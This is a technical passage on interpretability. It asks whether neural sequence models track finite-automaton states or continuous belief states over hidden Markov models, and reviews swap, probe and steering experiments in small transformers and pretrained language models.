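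Lee's recurrent model, trained on strings of eight symbols, gave the correct final state for all 250 test strings of 1,048,576 symbols. A GRU and two other baselines each got between two and six right, about as many as expected from guessing. The results were similar when the withheld pair of symbols came from a single set of objects, where the order of the two symbols changes the outcome.

The comparison is weaker than it appears from these numbers. The baselines also scored at chance on a separate order-dependent task with only six possible answers, so they may never have learned to track the order of the symbols. Lee's model received extra training on what individual symbols do, and its output stage rounds the stored state to the nearest of the 36 correct ones. Lee, who works at the company Attractor Dynamics, doesn't disclose how the model represents its state, so other researchers can't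 check the result with swaps.

Ordinary transformers can sometimes infer cases missing from their training. *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen* (2026) describes a two-layer transformer that predicts how a row of binary cells changes when each new value depends on whether the number of 1's nearby is odd or even. The transformer learned entries of the rule that were missing from its direct training. In a second task, another model inferred the combined effect of two operations that never appeared together in its training.

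Withholding a combination of state and symbol from training would test an automaton more directly. For the mod-4 counter, a trainer could leave out every string in which a b follows two, six, ten, etc. a's. The network would then have to infer the effect of b in state 2 from its effect in the other states. A network that inferred this wrongly might still implement an automaton, because one with a different transition there would fit the training strings equally well. Swapping state 2 into a run that continues with b would show which transition the network had learned.

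## What is the state when the sequence is generated at random?

In the mod-4 counter, the context determines the state. This is often not true of a *hidden Markov model*, which moves at random among a finite set of states and emits a symbol at each step. Its current state determines the probabilities of the symbols and of the next state, but an observer sees only the symbols.

Suppose a model has two hidden states, A and B. In state A it emits a with probability 0.8 and b with probability 0.2, and in state B these probabilities are reversed. After each symbol, it stays in the same state with probability 0.9 and otherwise switches. After the context "aaa" the model is probably in state A, but it could have produced the same symbols in state B. No network could determine the hidden state from the symbols alone, so a tester shouldn't expect a swap to transfer it.

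### Beliefs

What an ideal predictor can keep is a *belief*, which gives the probability of each hidden state. Let p be the probability that the next symbol will come from state A, and suppose that p starts at 0.5. If the predictor then reads an a, it updates p in three steps:

1. Multiply each state's probability by its chance of emitting a. This gives 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 for A and 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 for B.
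2. Divide by the total, 0.5, to get 0.8 and 0.2.
3. Allow for a switch. The new p is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74.

The probability that the next symbol is a is 0.8p + 0.2(1 − p), which is now 0.64.

| Context | p | Probability that a comes next |
|---|---|---|
| (empty) | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| a | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| aa | 0.84 | 0.70 |
| ab | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| aab | 0.55 | 0.53 |

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, write the update for any number of hidden states. Let η be the belief as a row of probabilities, and let T^(σ) be a matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the probability that state i emits σ and moves to state j. With **1** as a column of ones, the new belief is

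η′ = ηT^(σ) / (ηT^(σ)**1**).

The new belief depends only on the old one and the symbol, so beliefs act as the states of a machine with deterministic transitions. The one-step condition for implementing an automaton still applies, except that τ now maps activations to probabilities.

### Same predictions for every future

The Myhill–Nerode criterion also applies to random sequences. Two contexts u and v are *predictively equivalent* if P(x | u) = P(x | v) for every string x that might follow. As before, equivalent contexts remain equivalent when the same symbol is appended to both. Contexts with the same belief are always equivalent.

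Even a small model can have infinitely many of these classes. In the two-state example, p is 0.740 after "a", 0.835 after "aa", 0.862 after "aaa" and 0.869 after "aaaa", and it keeps rising towards 0.872 without reaching it. Each value of p gives a different probability for the next symbol, so no two of these contexts are equivalent, and no finite automaton can make exactly the right predictions.

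Grouping the contexts by their more probable hidden state doesn't produce an automaton either. A is more probable after both "a" and "aa", but after one more b, B is more probable for "ab" while A is still more probable for "aab". The current group and the next symbol therefore don't determine the next group.

For some models, an observer can hold only finitely many beliefs about the hidden state. Shai and colleagues describe a model with three hidden states that endlessly repeats a 0, a 1 and a random bit. An observer who doesn't know where the cycle began can have only seven different beliefs, so a seven-state machine can predict the sequence as well as possible. Predictions of the next symbol alone don't distinguish all seven. For example, after both "10" and "01", the next symbol is equally likely to be 0 or 1. But if it is 0, the symbol after that must be 1 in the first case and 0 in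 the second.

If the generator has m hidden states, suffixes of length m − 1 are enough to separate any two beliefs that make different predictions, even when there are infinitely many beliefs. The probability of a suffix x from belief η is ηT^(x)**1**, where T^(x) is the product of the matrices for the symbols in x. The vectors T^(x)**1** span at most m dimensions. Each time the maximum suffix length increases by one, the span gains at least one dimension until it stops growing, which happens by length m − 1.

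### Markovian Circuit Tracing

A few discrete states might still describe a network well enough. To find out when they do, *Markovian Circuit Tracing* (Abdullah X, 2026) trained 15 two-layer transformers on sequences from models with four hidden states and six symbols. The three versions of the generating model had the same transition probabilities, but their symbols revealed the hidden state to different degrees. For example, the first hidden state emitted its most common symbol 78% of the time in the easy version, 45% in the medium one and 24% in the hard one. Each version was used to train five networks, and all 15 predicted almost as well as an ideal predictor.

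X grouped the activations into four clusters with k-means and matched each cluster to a hidden state. On new sequences, he counted how often the network moved from one cluster to another and compared these frequencies with the true transition probabilities using KL divergence, where a lower value means a closer match. As controls, he repeated the analysis on untrained networks and with shuffled cluster labels.

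For the swaps, X replaced the activations at position 12 with those from another sequence in either the same cluster or a different one. He then measured how much the output changed, again as a KL divergence.

| Version | Transition error, trained | Untrained | Shuffled | Output change, different cluster | Output change, same cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.114 | 0.120 | 0.379 | 0.236 | 0.009 |
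| Medium | 0.221 | 0.271 | 0.355 | 0.080 | 0.007 |
| Hard | 0.360 | 0.350 | 0.367 | 0.003 | 0.001 |

In the easy version, the transition error was 0.114, compared with 0.379, but an untrained network did nearly as well, so the recovered transitions aren't evidence of anything the network learned. Training clearly helped only in the medium version, where it helped for all five seeds. In the hard version, the clusters were no better than random labels, which scored 0.359.

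The gap between different-cluster and same-cluster swaps fell from 0.227 to 0.072 and then to 0.002. Part of this fall is unavoidable, because when the symbols provide little information about the hidden state, even an ideal predictor's output hardly varies. The ratio between the two kinds of swap is a fairer comparison, and it also fell, from about 27 to 11 and then 3.

These swaps are weaker evidence for discrete states than they may seem. K-means groups similar activations, so swaps within a cluster should have smaller effects even if the network's states form a continuum. If the usual numbering of layers applies, X replaced the output of the last layer, so the network gives the prediction it would have given for the other sequence, and no later position can read the copied vector. The swaps then show that contexts in the same cluster have similar next-symbol predictions, but they don't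 test whether the network updates a copied state correctly.

X also replaced the activations with a cluster's average and compared the output with the true symbol probabilities for the matching hidden state. In the easy version, this reduced the divergence from 0.785 to 0.323, while the average of a wrong cluster raised it to 0.938. In the hard version, the right and wrong clusters gave almost the same divergence, 0.0223 and 0.0228.

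A second set of transition probabilities produced the same decline from easy to hard. But the evidence comes from one preprint about very small networks, with five seeds per version. X added the untrained control for transitions after the main experiment and gave k-means the correct number of hidden states.

### Probes that decode but do not steer

Another approach is to look for the belief itself. Shai and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer on sequences from Mess3, a model with three hidden states whose possible beliefs form a fractal pattern inside a triangle. A linear probe on the final activations recovered this pattern in detail. On another task with 36 beliefs, many of which give the same next-symbol prediction, they could recover the beliefs only by combining activations from all layers. The distances between the recovered beliefs matched the distances between the true ones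 (R² = 0.95) much better than the differences in next-symbol predictions (R² = 0.31), where R² is the share of variation that a fit explains.

*Pretty Linear Liars* (Emneby, Yocum and Allen, 2026) tests whether the Mess3 network uses the directions that such a probe finds. The researchers made the smallest change to the activations that would make the probe output a chosen belief, then compared the network's prediction with the correct one for that belief. The table gives mean squared errors for ordinary least squares, ridge regression (which penalises large weights) and distributed alignment search.

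| Method | Error in reading the belief | Error in the output after the change |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary least squares | 0.0001 | 0.214 |
| Ridge regression | 0.0040 | 0.0020 |
| Distributed alignment search | 0.0032 | 0.0019 |

The most accurate probe had virtually no effect on the output. The reason lies in how regression chooses its weights. Along each principal direction of the activations, the weight is

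w = c / (s² + λ/n),

where c is the direction's covariance with the target, s² is its variance, n is the number of examples and λ is the ridge penalty, which is 0 for ordinary least squares. A direction with variance 1 and covariance 1 gets a weight of 1. So does one where both are only 0.000001. With λ/n = 0.01, the weight of the first direction is still 0.99, but that of the second is 0.0001.

If a probe relies on directions in which the activations barely vary, a tiny change in the activations can change the belief it outputs, even though that change may not affect the rest of the network. In the Mess3 network, one direction with almost no variance accounted for 91.5% of the probe's squared weight.

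Testing the probe on new data wouldn't have exposed the problem. On held-out Mess3 sequences, the probe fitted by ordinary least squares was still about ten times more accurate than the one fitted by ridge regression, but intervening with it still didn't steer the output. Ridge regression doesn't guarantee a probe that steers the output either, since Emneby and colleagues chose its penalty by looking at the intervention results.

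The same pattern held for people's birth years in Llama-2-7B. Swaps along the least-squares direction left an error of 13.7 in the predicted decade, the same as making no swap. The direction from ridge regression reduced the error to 7.1 and the one from distributed alignment search to 6.4, so even the best direction gave only partial control.

### Swapping beliefs

In *Beliefs in Feedback*, Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026) avoided inverting a probe. They trained four-layer transformers on sequences produced by two simulated agents that respond to each other's actions. An observer who sees all the actions can keep a separate belief about each agent if the two beliefs start out independent. In their main example, the separate beliefs need 5 numbers, while a general joint belief would need 11.

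To swap a belief, they fitted a linear map in the opposite direction, from beliefs to activations:

h ≈ c + E₁b₁ + E₂b₂.

Here h is the vector of activations in the final layer, and b₁ and b₂ are the beliefs about the two agents. To replace b₁ with b₁′ from another sequence, they added E₁(b₁′ − b₁) to h. The output should then match an ideal predictor's output for b₁′ together with the old b₂, even if no real sequence leads to that combination. The score is the share of the distance to this target that the edit covers:

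1 − KL(edited output, target) / KL(unedited output, target).

The average was about 98%. Ehrlich and colleagues left out pairs whose predictions were too similar to tell apart, which removed 22–30% of the swaps.

They also inserted mixtures of the old and new beliefs. With an equal mixture, the output was 16 to 56 times closer to the ideal prediction for the mixture than to the prediction for either belief alone. This result is hard to reconcile with an output stage that distinguishes only a few discrete states.

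The method didn't work for every process. When one agent followed a different two-state process, the scores ranged from −41% to 90%. A negative score means the edit moved the output away from the target. Ehrlich and colleagues don't know why this happened. They edited only the final layer at the last position, so they showed that the network uses its beliefs to predict the next symbol, but not that it carries an edited belief forward.

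### Pretrained language models

Language models can predict these sequences from a long enough prompt, without further training. *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (Dai, Gao and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 such models on 75 hidden Markov models. The swaps used Qwen3-1.7B and 1,024 pairs of sequences whose most probable hidden states differed. Each swap copied the whole activation vector at one position, its part along the eight main directions of variation, or only the change needed to make a probe's output match the source sequence's belief.

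All three kinds of swap could steer the output, but in the model with noisy symbols and slow transitions, they failed in the earliest layers, even though a probe could already decode the belief there. In OLMo-2-1B, a weaker predictor, the belief could be decoded, but even copying the whole vector didn't steer the output.

Dai and colleagues also tried swapping the internal quantities of other prediction methods. Across both kinds of process they tested, the most effective swaps were those for a predictor that uses only the last few symbols. They conclude that language models approximate such a predictor rather than carry out ideal inference. But they scored each swap against that method's own prediction, which favors methods that already predict like the language model.

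Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) reach a more favourable conclusion about beliefs in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*. They gave six language models 20,000-symbol sequences generated by 40 hidden Markov models. At the best layer, linear probes recovered the beliefs with an R² of 0.83 to 0.99. Patching and steering the part of the activations that the probes identified left predictions about as accurate, but inserting an unrelated belief made them much worse. However, Qwen3.5-9B's predictions were typically only as accurate as those of a predictor that uses only the last three to five symbols.

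The two conclusions differ less than they seem to, because the latest symbols often determine the belief almost completely. To distinguish them, a tester needs contexts with the same recent symbols but different beliefs. In the two-state example, "abab" could follow either a long run of a's or a long run of b's. An ideal predictor then predicts "a" with probability 0.49 after the run of a's and 0.36 after the run of b's, while a predictor that remembers only four symbols gives the same probability in both cases. With "aaaa" in place of "abab", the ideal predictions differ by less than 0.01, so that pair would be a poor test.

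### Choosing between an automaton and a belief

The tester can begin by computing the ideal predictor's beliefs about the generator's hidden state, without looking at the network. If there are only finitely many beliefs, as in the cycle with a random bit, a finite automaton is the right target. Two contexts should share a state in this automaton exactly when they give the same predictions for every future. The automaton may therefore have more states than the generator.

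If there are infinitely many beliefs, a finite automaton can only approximate them. The approximation is reasonable when the symbols nearly reveal the hidden state, because the beliefs then gather near a few points. When the symbols are ambiguous and the hidden state changes slowly, the beliefs spread out, and any division into a few states will separate contexts that have almost the same distribution over future symbols. In that case, it is better to test for a continuous belief and score swaps by how close the output distribution is to the ideal one.

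But the network may not track the ideal belief. A predictor that uses only the last k symbols, from an alphabet of N, is a finite automaton with Nᵏ states once it has read k symbols. When Dai and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on a single hidden Markov model with three symbols, it attended mostly to the last six symbols, which corresponds to 3⁶ = 729 states. For such a network, a finite automaton is the right target even though the ideal predictor has infinitely many states.
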